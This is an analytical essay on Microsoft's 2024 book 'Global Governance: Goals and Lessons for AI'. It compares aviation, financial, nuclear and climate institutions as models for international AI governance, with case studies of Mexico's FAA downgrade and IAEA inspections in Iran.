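# Microsoft's "Global Governance: Goals and Lessons for AI" (2024)

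## How the collection was made, who wrote it and what it argues

Microsoft's *Global Governance: Goals and Lessons for AI*, published on 17 May 2024, is a collection of essays about how countries jointly govern technologies and markets that cross borders. Outside experts wrote the chapters on civil aviation, nuclear energy, particle physics, climate science and finance. Microsoft, which develops artificial intelligence (AI) and rents computing capacity to other developers, wrote the opening chapter, which sets out the company's proposals for governing AI.

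The collection grew out of a debate in 2023, when governments were looking for ways to control advanced AI and public figures proposed new bodies modelled on existing ones. One proposal was an "IAEA for AI", after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes to detect the diversion of material to weapons. Others were an "IPCC for AI", after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, and a counterpart to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. A scientific panel suits governments that do not yet agree on what the danger is, and an inspectorate becomes useful once they know what they want to prevent.

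### From a workshop to two editions

Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, and Natasha Crampton, its Chief Responsible AI Officer, signed the foreword. Crampton leads the Office of Responsible AI, which is in charge of the company's internal AI rules. The office dates from 2019, according to a timeline in Microsoft's *Emerging AI Trends and Responsible AI Shared* (2023). When Microsoft published an earlier policy paper on governing AI in May 2023, nearly 350 people at the company were working on responsible AI. Crampton also sat, in a personal capacity, on the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a panel of 39 experts that was developing recommendations on international AI governance while Microsoft was preparing the book.

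Smith and Crampton found the experts "through research and referrals from colleagues". In October 2023 they hosted the group at Microsoft's campus in Redmond, Washington, for a day-long workshop on the institutions' missions and histories. They then invited each expert to submit a case study or a chapter of theory. Microsoft chose the institutions because people had already named them in the 2023 debate. It did not set out to sample successes and failures, and every case study is about a body that still exists.

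After publication, Microsoft led or joined more than a dozen discussions of the book, according to the company's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). It hosted events in Seoul, Tokyo and São Luís in Brazil, and joined others in Geneva, Toronto, London, Paris and Brussels, where the hosts included universities and policy institutes. Microsoft published a revised edition on 23 September 2024, while the UN General Assembly was meeting. In a post about that session, Microsoft (2024) presented the book as a summary of the company's thinking, alongside the UN advisory body's newly released final report.

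In an editor's note to *Global governance*, Smith and Crampton (2024) explain what the revision took from the discussions. Participants wanted a more explicit focus on strong science, and wanted governments to quickly close the gaps where policymaking had run ahead of the science. Several suggested pharmaceuticals and cybersecurity as other fields to learn from. Many asked for a combination of old and new institutions, including a network of AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models), a series of AI summits and a report on the state of the science. All three were already in the May text, so participants were mostly asking for more weight on them. Smith and Crampton also give the UN a larger role, as a place to build consensus and shared reference points. They announced no new case studies with the revision.

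### The contributors

Eight people wrote the six outside chapters of the May edition. Besides the IAEA, the IPCC and CERN, the chapters cover the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body that sets aviation standards, and several financial bodies. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering, the Basel Committee sets standards for banks, and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) monitors threats to the financial system. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) hosts the Basel Committee and the FSB.

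| Author | Relevant experience | Institution | Function Microsoft assigns to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Julia C. Morse | Political scientist, University of California, Santa Barbara; wrote a book on the FATF's blacklist | All of them, compared | None (history and theory) |
| David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz | Aviation lawyers at the firm Cozen O'Connor | ICAO | Setting standards |
| Sir Christopher Llewellyn Smith | Physicist, University of Oxford; Director General of CERN, 1994–1998 | CERN | Widening access to resources |
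| Trevor Findlay | University of Melbourne; formerly on a UN advisory board on disarmament | IAEA | Managing global risks; setting standards; widening access to resources |
| Diana Liverman and Youba Sokona | Liverman: geographer, University of Arizona, and IPCC lead author. Sokona: IPCC vice-chair and lead author | IPCC | Building scientific consensus |
| Christina Parajon Skinner | Legal scholar, Wharton School, University of Pennsylvania; formerly legal counsel at the Bank of England | FATF, Basel Committee, FSB, BIS | Setting standards (FATF, Basel, FSB); managing global risks (FSB) |

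Several of these authors have inside knowledge of their institutions. Llewellyn Smith ran CERN, Sokona helped to lead the IPCC, and Skinner's CV (2024) lists two years in the Bank of England's legal directorate. This experience helps them describe in detail how decisions get made, but it also makes it harder for them to be detached. Microsoft thanks the contributors for their "time and knowledge" but does not disclose whether it paid them, and no other source settles the question.

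### Layers, outcomes and functions

Microsoft's own chapter starts by dividing AI governance into three layers: industry standards, domestic regulation and international governance. Industry standards are the technical specifications and working practices for safety and security. Companies play a large part in writing them because the private sector builds the technology, while academics and civil society groups contribute research. The other two layers build on these standards, so AI companies help write the standards that public authorities rely on both domestically and internationally. Domestic regulation applies either to one sector, such as health, or to the whole economy. International governance covers only problems that require or benefit from cooperation across borders. Microsoft gives the example of a company developing an AI system in one country and someone in another country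 misusing it to attack a third.

For the international layer, Microsoft names three outcomes to aim at:

- *Globally significant risk governance* means watching for and responding to the most severe cross-border dangers, such as AI help in making chemical or biological weapons, or the deployment of increasingly autonomous systems.
- *Regulatory interoperability* means national rules consistent enough that compliance in one country counts for much of the work in another.
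- *Inclusive progress* means broad access to AI's benefits and to the means of developing it.

The definition of a globally significant risk also requires "broadly shared agreement regarding the need for coordinated action". A danger that governments still dispute would therefore fall outside it, however severe it turned out to be.

Four governance functions are meant to bring about these three outcomes. Monitoring and managing global risks directly supports risk governance. Setting common standards supports risk governance and interoperability, and helps developers everywhere join global supply chains. Building scientific consensus supports all three outcomes, since governments cannot align their rules if they measure capabilities and risks differently. Widening access to resources supports inclusive progress and, Microsoft argues, interoperability, because more people would then have the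 skills to apply common safety practices.

Microsoft uses the example of finance to argue that monitoring should be a separate function, even where good standards exist. Regulators already had the Basel Committee's general standards for banks and the FATF's standards on a specific kind of crime, and the global financial crisis happened anyway. Governments then needed the FSB to organise a response and look out for the next threat. For AI, this suggests that rules written for known risks will miss some new ones, so someone has to keep looking for them.

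All this supports the chapter's main claim that the 2023 debate had asked the wrong question. Smith and Crampton write that they came to care more about which functions AI needs than about which institution offers the best analogy. The case studies partly support this view. ICAO rests on a treaty and the FATF does not, yet both set standards and check whether countries apply them. The IAEA performs three of the four functions alone, while in finance several bodies share the work. Microsoft concludes that a coherent system can develop in two ways. One institution can take on more functions over time, as the IAEA did, or loosely connected bodies can complement each other, as in finance. Microsoft expects AI to follow something like the second route.

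The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, reached the same view in March 2024, arguing that AI governance would take the form of a regime complex. Political scientists use this term for several formal and informal bodies that work on one issue, sometimes together and sometimes in competition. Carnegie pointed out that the UN advisory body, in its interim report of December 2023, also assumed there would be several institutions but did not settle how closely to link them. Brookings, in a later piece on a network design for AI policy, acknowledges that the many separate efforts can look confusing, incoherent or conflicting.

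Arguments for a single model have continued. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2024) called for an intergovernmental panel on AI because the IPCC's evidence had ended serious debate about whether to act on climate change. An article in Fortune (2026) rejected the nuclear analogy and argued that the FATF is the better guide. Nuclear weapons were state programmes with identifiable facilities, it argued, whereas private companies build AI on commercial infrastructure that already spans the world. A government could accept both positions, since the first is about agreeing on facts and the second is about enforcing rules. Microsoft's vocabulary helps to distinguish these two aims.

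It also leaves out the particular bargains that produced the functions of existing institutions, and a function may not survive without its bargain. Morse's essay in the book contains the clearest statement of this problem. States accepted the IAEA's intrusive inspections because they received nuclear technology that they could not otherwise get, and because American and Soviet interests happened to coincide. Anyone who wants the IAEA's monitoring function for AI needs to say what countries would receive in exchange.

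### Morse on how international bodies changed, and what they are for

Morse's chapter covers the history and most of the theory. International organisations were rare before the Second World War, and people knew them mainly for failures such as the League of Nations. The war changed that. Franklin Roosevelt concluded that a new organisation would need the power to enforce its decisions and the United States as a member, and the UN was founded in 1945. The number of treaty-based organisations (those created by a treaty that states have ratified) rose from 66 to 313 between 1945 and the end of the Cold War. That is almost a fivefold increase, though Morse calls it "more than doubled" in one place and "more than tripled" in another. She suggests three likely causes: the United States' wish to build its leadership into lasting institutions, the spread of shared norms, and the growing number of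 countries.

After the Cold War, states turned increasingly to task forces, clubs and forums, because treaties take years to negotiate and were poorly suited to problems such as money laundering or intelligence cooperation. These informal bodies have no legal status, a small secretariat or none, and usually fewer members than formal organizations. Nearly 150 of them now exist, more than double the number at the end of the Cold War, while the number of formal organizations has stagnated. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) began in 1989 as an informal initiative of the G7 group of rich democracies. It had 39 members when Morse wrote, plus a large network of associated countries.

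The two kinds of body can strengthen each other. The FATF's recommendations are soft law, meaning agreed standards that are not binding until countries write them into their own law. States have inserted the recommendations on terrorist financing into UN Security Council resolutions, which gives them legal weight that the FATF could not. The bodies can also compete, and Morse notes that when many of them work on an issue, it becomes hard to tell which one caused a result.

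Morse compares the cases using the work of Robert Keohane, a political scientist who asked in *After Hegemony* (1984) why states create international institutions. Morse restates his answer in plainer words, saying that institutions help information flow, increase the consequences of breaking rules, and lower the costs of cooperating.

Information includes shared understanding and verification as well as data. The IPCC helped governments agree on what the climate problem was, ICAO gave them common expectations about safe flight, and the IAEA checks what they declare. Morse sees a trade-off in how many countries take part. Wide participation makes a shared finding more legitimate, but it also lets reluctant countries delay action by saying they are waiting for the final consensus. A small group of like-minded states can move faster but then has to work harder to win everyone else's acceptance.

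Consequences take several forms. A poor report can damage a country's reputation. Other states may act on it, as when the United States and the European Union restrict flights from countries with weak safety oversight, or banks may, as when they charge more to clients from countries on the FATF's lists. The IAEA has the strongest formal route, since it can refer a country to the Security Council, but Morse's example shows how little that can achieve. The agency referred North Korea in 1993 after the country refused a special inspection, and the Council called for compliance without punishing it. (Morse dates the first sanctions to 1996. They came in October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test.)

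Countries cooperate more easily when the same officials meet year after year, when a secretariat keeps expertise in one place, or when scientists share a laboratory. But networks of officials can turn into clubs that shut out developing countries, secretariats tend to expand their authority in ways that states did not foresee, and governments can ignore the scientists.

Morse draws five lessons for AI from this comparison. The most important is that governments should settle the objective before they design the institution, and she offers a rule for doing so:

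- If states do not agree that AI poses significant risks, they need a shared base of knowledge, and the IPCC is perhaps the best model.
- If the risks are clear and good practice would avoid them, a standard-setter like the Basel Committee might work.
- If some risks are clear but some parties will probably ignore the standards, governments need standards plus enforcement by outsiders, as with the FATF or ICAO.

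The rule is useful because it ties each model to a diagnosis of the problem. But governments may disagree about the diagnosis, and AI can present all three situations at once, with wide agreement about biological weapons and very little about other dangers. Morse allows for this, and ends by saying that one body could assess risks, another could set standards and a third could promote the transfer of technology, which is close to Microsoft's list of functions.

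Her remaining lessons are about politics and timing. Strong institutions need powerful backers with the expertise to write standards and the market power to enforce them. Historically, that backer has most often been the United States. Countries that move first have more say over the norms. Early agreements need not be complete, because most organisations widen their mandates later. Legal authority is a poor guide to effect. The FATF has no legal status but has spread its recommendations to some 200 economies, while the Security Council can authorise force but rarely does. Any new AI body will have to find a place among more than 400 existing organisations, some of which will want a part in its work.

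Morse supports her advice to start small with the example of counterterrorism. Countries have concluded 13 international conventions and protocols against particular kinds of terrorism without agreeing on what terrorism is. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council required every state to legislate against terrorism, again without defining it. The General Assembly has spent more than 20 years negotiating a comprehensive convention without finishing it. Morse concludes that governments can cooperate on practical measures while they still disagree about principles. For AI, she would begin with something like biological weapons and leave military uses for later.

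The example is persuasive about speed, though part of the speed came from the Security Council, which has 15 members and can bind all other UN members. No body has comparable authority over AI. Microsoft reports that participants in its 2024 discussions, after the book came out, stressed the importance of reaching consensus on how to define AI risk, but Morse argues that waiting for such a consensus can delay action by decades.

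Microsoft closes the book with six lessons of its own. Like Morse's, they cover leadership, clear aims and gradual evolution, and they add scientific grounding and collaboration between governments, companies and civil society. None of the six covers consequences for breaking the rules, which are one of the three parts of Keohane's theory and the deciding factor in one branch of Morse's rule.

### The follow-up on testing

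The suggestion about pharmaceuticals and cybersecurity led to a second project. In December 2024 the Office of Responsible AI gathered experts in civil aviation, cybersecurity, financial services, genome editing, medical devices, nanoscience, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals to ask how each field tests for risk. Microsoft published their case studies in 2025 with an overview, *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, which names feedback on the book as one of its starting points. Microsoft Research also released an accompanying podcast series, *AI Testing and Evaluation* (2025), whose episode on pharmaceuticals and medical devices appeared on 7 July.

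The method was the same as in 2023, but the question narrowed from which international functions AI needs to how to know whether a test result is reliable. All eight groups of experts described trade-offs among safety, efficiency and innovation. Aviation, medical devices, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals rely on strict testing before use, which gives strong assurance but is slow and expensive to adapt. In cybersecurity and bank stress testing, the systems' surroundings keep changing, so testers focus more on finding weaknesses to fix than on giving a pass or fail verdict. The experts also warned that early choices about testing are hard to undo.

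Microsoft concluded from the cases that a useful test needs a precise account of what it measures and why, a standard way of running it, and results that decision-makers can interpret. The chapters on genome editing and nanoscience are the most relevant to the 2024 book, because those technologies, like AI, have many uses with very different risks. Experts in both fields found it difficult to set risk thresholds before anyone had applied the technology to a particular purpose. In the 2024 book, Microsoft had hoped that a network of AI safety institutes would standardise such thresholds for the most capable models.

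## Aviation and finance: common standards without a central enforcer

International airlines follow common safety rules and large banks follow common capital standards, but no international body can fine a country for ignoring them. ICAO and the financial standard-setters write the rules and check whether countries follow them. Any punishment comes from governments that control access to a large market, or from banks that decide a client has become too risky.

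### How an ICAO standard becomes national law

ICAO is based on the Chicago Convention, a treaty that 52 nations negotiated in 1944 and that now has 193 member states. ICAO manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices in 19 annexes to the Convention, covering subjects such as pilot licences, flight recorders and aircraft noise. Under the Convention, states are expected to conform to standards, but only to try to follow recommended practices.

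In their chapter of Microsoft's book, David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz describe the route from proposal to law. A tighter rule on carrying lithium batteries, which catch fire easily, would go through these steps:

1. The Council, ICAO's governing body of 36 states, takes up the problem on its own initiative or at the request of the Assembly, where all members sit. It refers the proposal to the Air Navigation Commission.
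2. The Commission, which has 19 members, gives the proposal to the relevant one of its 17 technical panels, in this case the panel on dangerous goods. The panel researches the problem and may draft a standard.
3. The Commission reviews the draft and sends it to states and industry for comment. Heffernan and Schwartz leave this consultation out, but ICAO's own magazine describes it in *The making of a new ICAO Standard*. The Commission then makes a final recommendation, with an impact assessment and an implementation plan.
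4. The Council votes. Adoption takes two-thirds of its members, which means 24 of the 36.
5. Member states have three months to object. Unless a majority of them do so, the standard takes effect four months after the Council adopted it.
6. Each state writes the standard into its own law, or notifies ICAO of a "difference", meaning that it intends to deviate from some part of it.

The journey from first proposal to adoption usually takes about two years.

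The fifth step is important because ICAO treats silence as consent, so opponents of a standard would have to find 97 governments willing to object. A new treaty, by contrast, binds only the governments that join it. Most of the politics happens at the start and end of the process, when governments choose the aim and approve the result. Specialists settle the details in between. States nominate the commissioners, but according to ICAO's *Air Navigation Commission* page, the commissioners act independently and do not represent any country or region. Heffernan and Schwartz describe this middle stage as less politicised, though never entirely free of politics.

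ICAO has the least control over the final step, when states put its standards into national law. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally copies ICAO standards into its regulations, but American law requires public notice and comment first, which can cause delays. When ICAO adopted a standard on engine emissions, the Environmental Protection Agency had to make its own matching rule. A state that has told ICAO its rules differ from a standard still has a reason to comply eventually, because other states can withhold approvals from its airlines.

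### Audits and their limits

ICAO audits governments and leaves airlines and airports to national regulators. Uniting Aviation's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* explains that the auditors check whether a state has the laws, inspectors, technical expertise and oversight systems that safe flying requires. They convert the results into a percentage score for "effective implementation".

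In ICAO's *USOAP Report 2022–2024*, states' average audit score for the period was 68.67%, and only 56.05% for accident investigation. African Pilot (2026) reported that the global average was 70.4% by spring 2026. After eight decades of common standards, the average state still falls short on about 30% of what the auditors check.

Some countries' scores change a lot between audits. Nigeria's overall score rose from 70.23% to 91.45% after a 2023 audit that focused mostly on its airports. Canada's fell from 95 out of 100 in 2005 to 64 in a later audit, according to AVweb's *Canada Barely Passes ICAO Audit*. Canadian airlines and the transport department replied that the auditors had examined regulatory oversight, not the safety of the aircraft, which they maintained was among the best in the world. They had a point about what the score measures, since a country with a weak regulator can still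 have safe airlines, at least for a while.

ICAO cannot penalize a state for a low score. The Convention lets states bring disputes to the Council, and the Assembly can suspend the vote of a member that defaults on its obligations, but states rarely use the dispute procedure because their bilateral air agreements offer quicker ones. The real penalties come from regulators in large markets. The European Union bans individual airlines with serious safety deficiencies. The FAA rates whole countries, assigning Category 1 if the national regulator meets ICAO standards and Category 2 if it does not. A Category 2 rating is damaging because the United States is the world's largest market for air services.

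### The downgrade of Mexico

The FAA reassessed Mexico's aviation regulator between October 2020 and February 2021, and lowered the country's safety rating to Category 2 on 25 May 2021. In *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment* (2021), the agency stressed that it judges countries against ICAO's minimum standards, not American regulations. It reported several areas of non-compliance but never made the details public, according to Travel Weekly's *FAA restores top safety rating for Mexico's civil aviation*. Mexico's transport minister later told deputies that there were 39 findings to correct, Milenio (2022) reported.

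The formal penalty was narrow. Mexican airlines could keep flying their existing routes to the United States, but they could not add routes, fly existing ones more often or switch to larger aircraft. American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican flights under their own flight codes. This ban applied in only one direction, so Delta had to take its code off Aeromexico's flights while Aeromexico could leave its code on Delta's, according to AIN's *FAA Downgrades Mexico’s Safety Rating to Category 2* (2021).

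The downgrade was costly because it froze Mexican services at their May 2021 level, just before travel recovered from the pandemic. Madry (2023) reported for Reuters that Aeromexico received new planes it could not fly to the United States and that Volaris had to hold back planned routes. One Mexican deputy complained that American carriers had announced 35 new routes in the meantime while Mexico could open none.

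Estimates of the loss vary. In August 2022 Aviación al Día (2022) reported a loss of $460 million and 2.3 million passengers, citing a study by a tourism business council and a university research centre. In June 2023 the head of Mexico's air transport chamber told journalists that the airlines had lost more than $1 billion. Both estimates come from groups that wanted the rating back, so they are best read as rough indications of scale.

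The figures for market share conflict more sharply. In Courthouse News's *FAA restores Mexico's top air safety rating*, Rogelio Rodríguez, a lawyer and former official of the Mexican regulator, said that Mexican airlines' share of traffic with the United States had fallen from about 35% to between 16% and 18%, and that he considered the damage irreversible. The regulator's statistics, reported in Mexico Now's *Mexican airlines recover market share against U.S. airlines*, show the share falling from 26.5% in May 2021 to 21% in March 2022, then rising to 27.3% in November 2023, two months after the upgrade. I trust the dated series more than a round estimate given in an interview. It suggests that the sanction hurt the airlines badly while it lasted but did little permanent damage.

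Mexico regained the rating by changing its law and addressing the findings with American help. In April 2023 the lower house voted 470 to 0, with one abstention, for reforms that gave the regulator clearer legal powers to issue technical rules (Cámara de Diputados, 2023). The reforms became law on 3 May (Diario Oficial de la Federación, *Decreto por el que se reforman, adicionan y derogan diversas disposiciones*, 2023). The FAA sent safety experts to Mexico several times under technical assistance agreements (FAA, *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status*, 2023). An audit in June still found three low-level problems, including one with medical examinations for aviation workers. A week later the regulator said it would temporarily accept expired medical certificates because few centres were carrying out the examinations. The FAA restored Category 1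 on 14 September 2023, almost 28 months after the downgrade.

A near-unanimous vote in a divided legislature is good evidence that losing market access pushes lawmakers to act, but weaker evidence that compliance will last. The FAA had already downgraded Mexico in July 2010, and Mexico made reforms and recovered its rating before being downgraded again.

Rodríguez also called the downgrade protectionist, and it did give American airlines an advantage, whatever the motive. Mexican deputies from several parties accepted that the regulator needed stronger powers, which suggests the FAA did not invent the problem. But the FAA did not publish its detailed findings, so outsiders could not judge whether the penalty was proportionate. Any system that relies on a powerful state to enforce common standards will face suspicions of protectionism when that state's own companies benefit.

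### Where ICAO's authority runs out

Heffernan and Schwartz admire ICAO, but mostly for its work on safety. Bureaucracy and politics among 193 governments slow the organization down in an emergency. When a type of aircraft looks dangerous, as the Boeing 737 MAX did, individual states have to ground it.

Emissions have been harder to regulate. Commercial aircraft produce about 2.5% of global carbon emissions, and the EU, impatient with the talks at ICAO, designed its own emissions trading scheme to cover foreign airlines as well. ICAO's compromise was CORSIA, a carbon offsetting scheme with a voluntary phase through 2026 and a mandatory one from 2027. When the chapter appeared in 2024, China and Russia were refusing to join the voluntary phase, arguing that the targets penalised developing countries, and the EU was threatening to bring back its own scheme if CORSIA fell behind schedule. Heffernan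 and Schwartz worry that CORSIA's collapse would push states back towards unilateral measures and also weaken ICAO's authority over safety.

States already act alone on security, and have done so more often since the attacks of 11 September 2001. A foreign airline flying to the United States must send passenger data in advance and accept American screening requirements. The United States can turn away an airline that refuses, whatever the Convention provides on access to airports.

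Every government wants to prevent plane crashes, and a crash abroad can kill its citizens, so states accept common safety rules. They disagree about who should pay for cutting emissions and whom to trust with security, and ICAO's procedures have not resolved those disagreements.

### Four financial bodies and their soft law

In finance there is not even a treaty behind most of the standards. Christina Parajon Skinner's chapter covers four bodies with overlapping histories.

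| Body | Origin | Participants | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank for International Settlements (BIS) | 1930, to handle German reparations | 63 central banks own it | Offers central banks a forum and financial services; hosts the Basel Committee and the FSB |
| Basel Committee | 1974, after a West German bank failed | 45 institutions from 28 jurisdictions | Sets standards for banks' capital and liquidity |
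| Financial Stability Board (FSB) | 2009, replacing a forum from 1999 | Finance ministries, central banks and regulators, mainly from G20 countries | Looks for emerging risks; coordinates policy across the financial sector |
| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | 1989, as a G7 initiative | Nearly 40 members | Sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation |

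(Skinner places the FSB's creation at the G20's Cannes summit. That summit took place in 2011, when the board was already two years old.)

The charters of the Basel Committee, the FSB and the FATF confirm that their standards are soft law. The standards still shape national rules, partly because members promise in the Basel and FATF charters to implement them. The officials who set the standards come from the central banks and agencies that supervise banks at home, so they can often keep that promise. Regulators also want to prevent what Skinner calls regulatory arbitrage, in which risky business moves to the country with the laxest rules.

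Regulators can agree on soft law quickly, but countries can be slow to implement it. Regulators were able to adopt the third Basel accord in 2010, soon after the financial crisis, because they had no treaty to renegotiate. The United States was still completing its implementation when Skinner's chapter came out in 2024.

Once states agree on a standard, the main pressure on them to put it into law is peer review. The FSB reviews how well its members apply a particular standard, and also examines countries one at a time. The Basel Committee publishes a dashboard of each member's progress and sends teams from other jurisdictions to assess and grade members. In the FATF's version, the mutual evaluation, a country shows assessors its laws and regulations to demonstrate technical compliance. The assessors also visit to judge effectiveness, and the country has to produce evidence that its measures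 work. The FATF publishes all the reports.

The FATF also goes further than the others. Since 2010 it has kept a "grey" list and a "black" list of countries that fall short of its standards, which it announces three times a year. Officially the lists are not coercive, but foreign banks charge clients from listed countries more and typically take longer over their transactions. These costs and delays affect honest businesses in the listed country as well as its banking sector, which therefore has a reason to want reform.

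### Does the FATF's method work?

The book's contributors seem to disagree about how well the FATF secures compliance. Morse writes that market enforcement has been "extremely effective" at getting countries to improve their compliance, and Microsoft calls the FATF's peer review "nimble and effective". But Skinner writes that the FATF has historically had more difficulty than the Basel Committee in securing widespread compliance.

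Morse and Skinner disagree partly because they are answering different questions. Morse asks whether a country improves under pressure, while Skinner asks how many countries comply. The Basel Committee mainly needs cooperation from places that are home to large international banks, which tend to have capable supervisors. Money launderers can use almost any country, and increasingly use crypto assets, property and art as well as banks. The FATF therefore needs cooperation from governments with little capacity or little interest, so it could have a stronger means of pressure than the Basel Committee and still have a worse compliance record.

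The chapters do not settle how effective the FATF has been. Morse gives no compliance rates and refers readers to her book on the blacklist. Her figure of 200 economies includes all those the FATF's recommendations have reached, whether or not they enforce them. Skinner cites estimates that criminals launder between 2% and 5% of global GDP a year, or roughly $1.6 trillion to $4 trillion. Because that range is so wide and comes with no earlier figure for comparison, it cannot show whether the FATF has made a difference. A proper test would compare listed countries with similar unlisted ones, and would look separately at the laws they passed and the laundering they stopped.

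There is reason to expect different results on those two measures, because a government that wants to get off a list can pass a law within months but needs far longer to build a force of competent investigators. Mexico's experience in aviation is consistent with this. It passed legislation under pressure, then was downgraded again eleven years after the first downgrade. The FATF also lets countries concentrate on the areas where they judge their own risks to be highest. Skinner explains this flexibility as necessary to get countries to participate, but it also makes it harder to tell exactly which countries are complying.

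Skinner's deeper objection, which would stand even if Morse were entirely right, is that no legislature authorised these bodies and the central bankers and regulators who run them do not answer to voters. Yet the bodies' standards often end up in national law and can be very costly for the firms concerned. The bodies consult the public, but outsiders can rarely find out who sits in the working groups or what interests those people have. Skinner warns that this opacity makes it easy for special interests to capture the process, and that stricter standards will attract more questions about legitimacy. None of Microsoft's six closing lessons addresses this problem, although technology companies would presumably supply many of the experts for any equivalent body on AI.

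### What AI would need

For this kind of enforcement to work on AI, states would have to fear losing access to something. Mexico gave way because its airlines needed American routes and could not replace them. The equivalent for AI might be customers in a large market, or computing capacity and advanced models that a country cannot produce for itself. Such pressure would work best on countries that depend on foreign technology, and much less well on a country with its own chips, developers and large home market. The dispute over CORSIA shows that big states can stay out of a scheme they consider unfair. The enforcing government would also often be judging its own companies' competitors, so it would need to publish its findings in more detail than the FAA did.

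The standards would also have to be auditable. An inspector could already check whether a country has an AI law, a regulator with trained staff and a duty to report serious incidents, roughly as ICAO does for aviation. Checking whether the models themselves are safe requires agreed measurements, and Microsoft acknowledges that the usual measure, the amount of computation used in training, does not directly indicate dangerous capabilities. Without better measurements, a government could score well on oversight while a developer in its territory released a dangerous model.

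## Nuclear inspection, climate assessment and a shared laboratory

The IAEA's inspections require more of governments than anything the IPCC or CERN does. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, test how enriched it is and compare the result with what a government has declared. AI regulators still lack a quantity they can measure in this way.

### The bargain behind nuclear inspection

US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953 as a kind of bank. Countries with advanced nuclear programmes would deposit material, and the agency would pass it on for use in medicine, farming and power stations. In his chapter of Microsoft's book, Trevor Findlay explains that the scheme was meant to shrink the stocks available for bombs and give other countries less reason to seek their own. The agency opened in Vienna in 1957 but never became such a bank, partly because the United States and then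 the Soviet Union supplied other countries directly.

The exchange of technology for inspection that Morse describes replaced it. This exchange also gives states some assurance that their neighbours are not building bombs. Findlay calls the inspection system "the most radical impingement on national sovereignty yet devised". Inspection was voluntary at first and came with supplies of nuclear material. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, in force since 1970, made it compulsory for members without nuclear weapons.

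The IAEA calls its inspection system safeguards. A state first declares the type, amount and location of its nuclear material. Inspectors then audit the accounts to check that everything that entered a plant has either left it or is still there. The agency has only about 200 inspectors, so between visits it relies on seals and remote cameras to detect tampering with material. Laboratory analysis of samples helps confirm that the material is what the state declared. A secret plant would not appear in the accounts, so analysts also study satellite images, published information and, in extreme cases, intelligence from member states.

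The discovery in 1991 that Iraq had a secret weapons programme exposed this weakness. The IAEA then drew up the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors access to more information and places. Most states have accepted it, but Findlay lists Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Syria among those that had not.

A board of 35 governments judges suspected violations by simple majority, and no member has a veto. The board can refer a case to the UN Security Council, as it did with North Korea. The Council can then impose sanctions, but any of five countries can veto them.

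Those five countries (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are the NPT's official nuclear powers. They accept safeguards only voluntarily and hold virtually permanent seats on the board. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, yet they can sit on the board and judge countries that did. Findlay says these oddities arose because the agency is older than the treaty it came to enforce. (He puts the gap at two decades, but his own dates, 1957 and 1968, are 11 years apart.) He would prefer that states create an agency in the same treaty it enforces, as they did for chemical weapons.

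The IAEA has much weaker powers over accidents. States promise only their best efforts on nuclear safety, and they report voluntarily. They did not accept compulsory safety inspections even after the disasters at Chernobyl in 1986 (the book says 1996) and Fukushima in 2011. Findlay finds that visiting expert missions have improved safety, but that agreed standards tend to be only as strict as the least willing states will accept. An "IAEA for AI" meant to prevent accidents as well as deliberate misuse would therefore have to do more than the IAEA can.

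### Iran and the limits of access

Inspectors can quickly lose track of material they have measured closely, as they did in Iran. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began its bombing campaign that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear facilities on 22 June.

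The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to the board, describes what followed. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. In September the two sides agreed on new procedures, which Iran cancelled in November. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities, but in the months before the 4 June report, inspectors had access only to the Bushehr power station.

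Just before the first attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. The IAEA now cannot say how much enriched uranium Iran has or where it is. Satellite images showed regular traffic around the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but could not show what the vehicles were carrying.

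Iran's ambassador to the agency said that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran's president offered inspections, but only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. That spring, inspectors also had no access to ten facilities that the June 2025 attacks had left untouched. Bomb damage does not explain that lack of access, though the renewed war may explain some of it.

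On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral of Iran in 20 years. After the 2006 referral, the Council passed a series of resolutions imposing sanctions. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) judged sanctions unlikely this time because Russia and China, which had both voted against the referral, could veto them. In October, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, asked the Council for immediate access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). A month later inspectors still could not enter the bombed sites, and four Western governments said there was no technical reason for the delay, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

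Iran's case is partly a success for safeguards, because before the attacks the world knew almost to the kilogram how much highly enriched uranium Iran had declared. But inspections depend on the state's consent and on other states not attacking the inspected sites. Governments may conclude that declaring sensitive AI facilities would help other states target them.

### Findlay's advice, and his own objection

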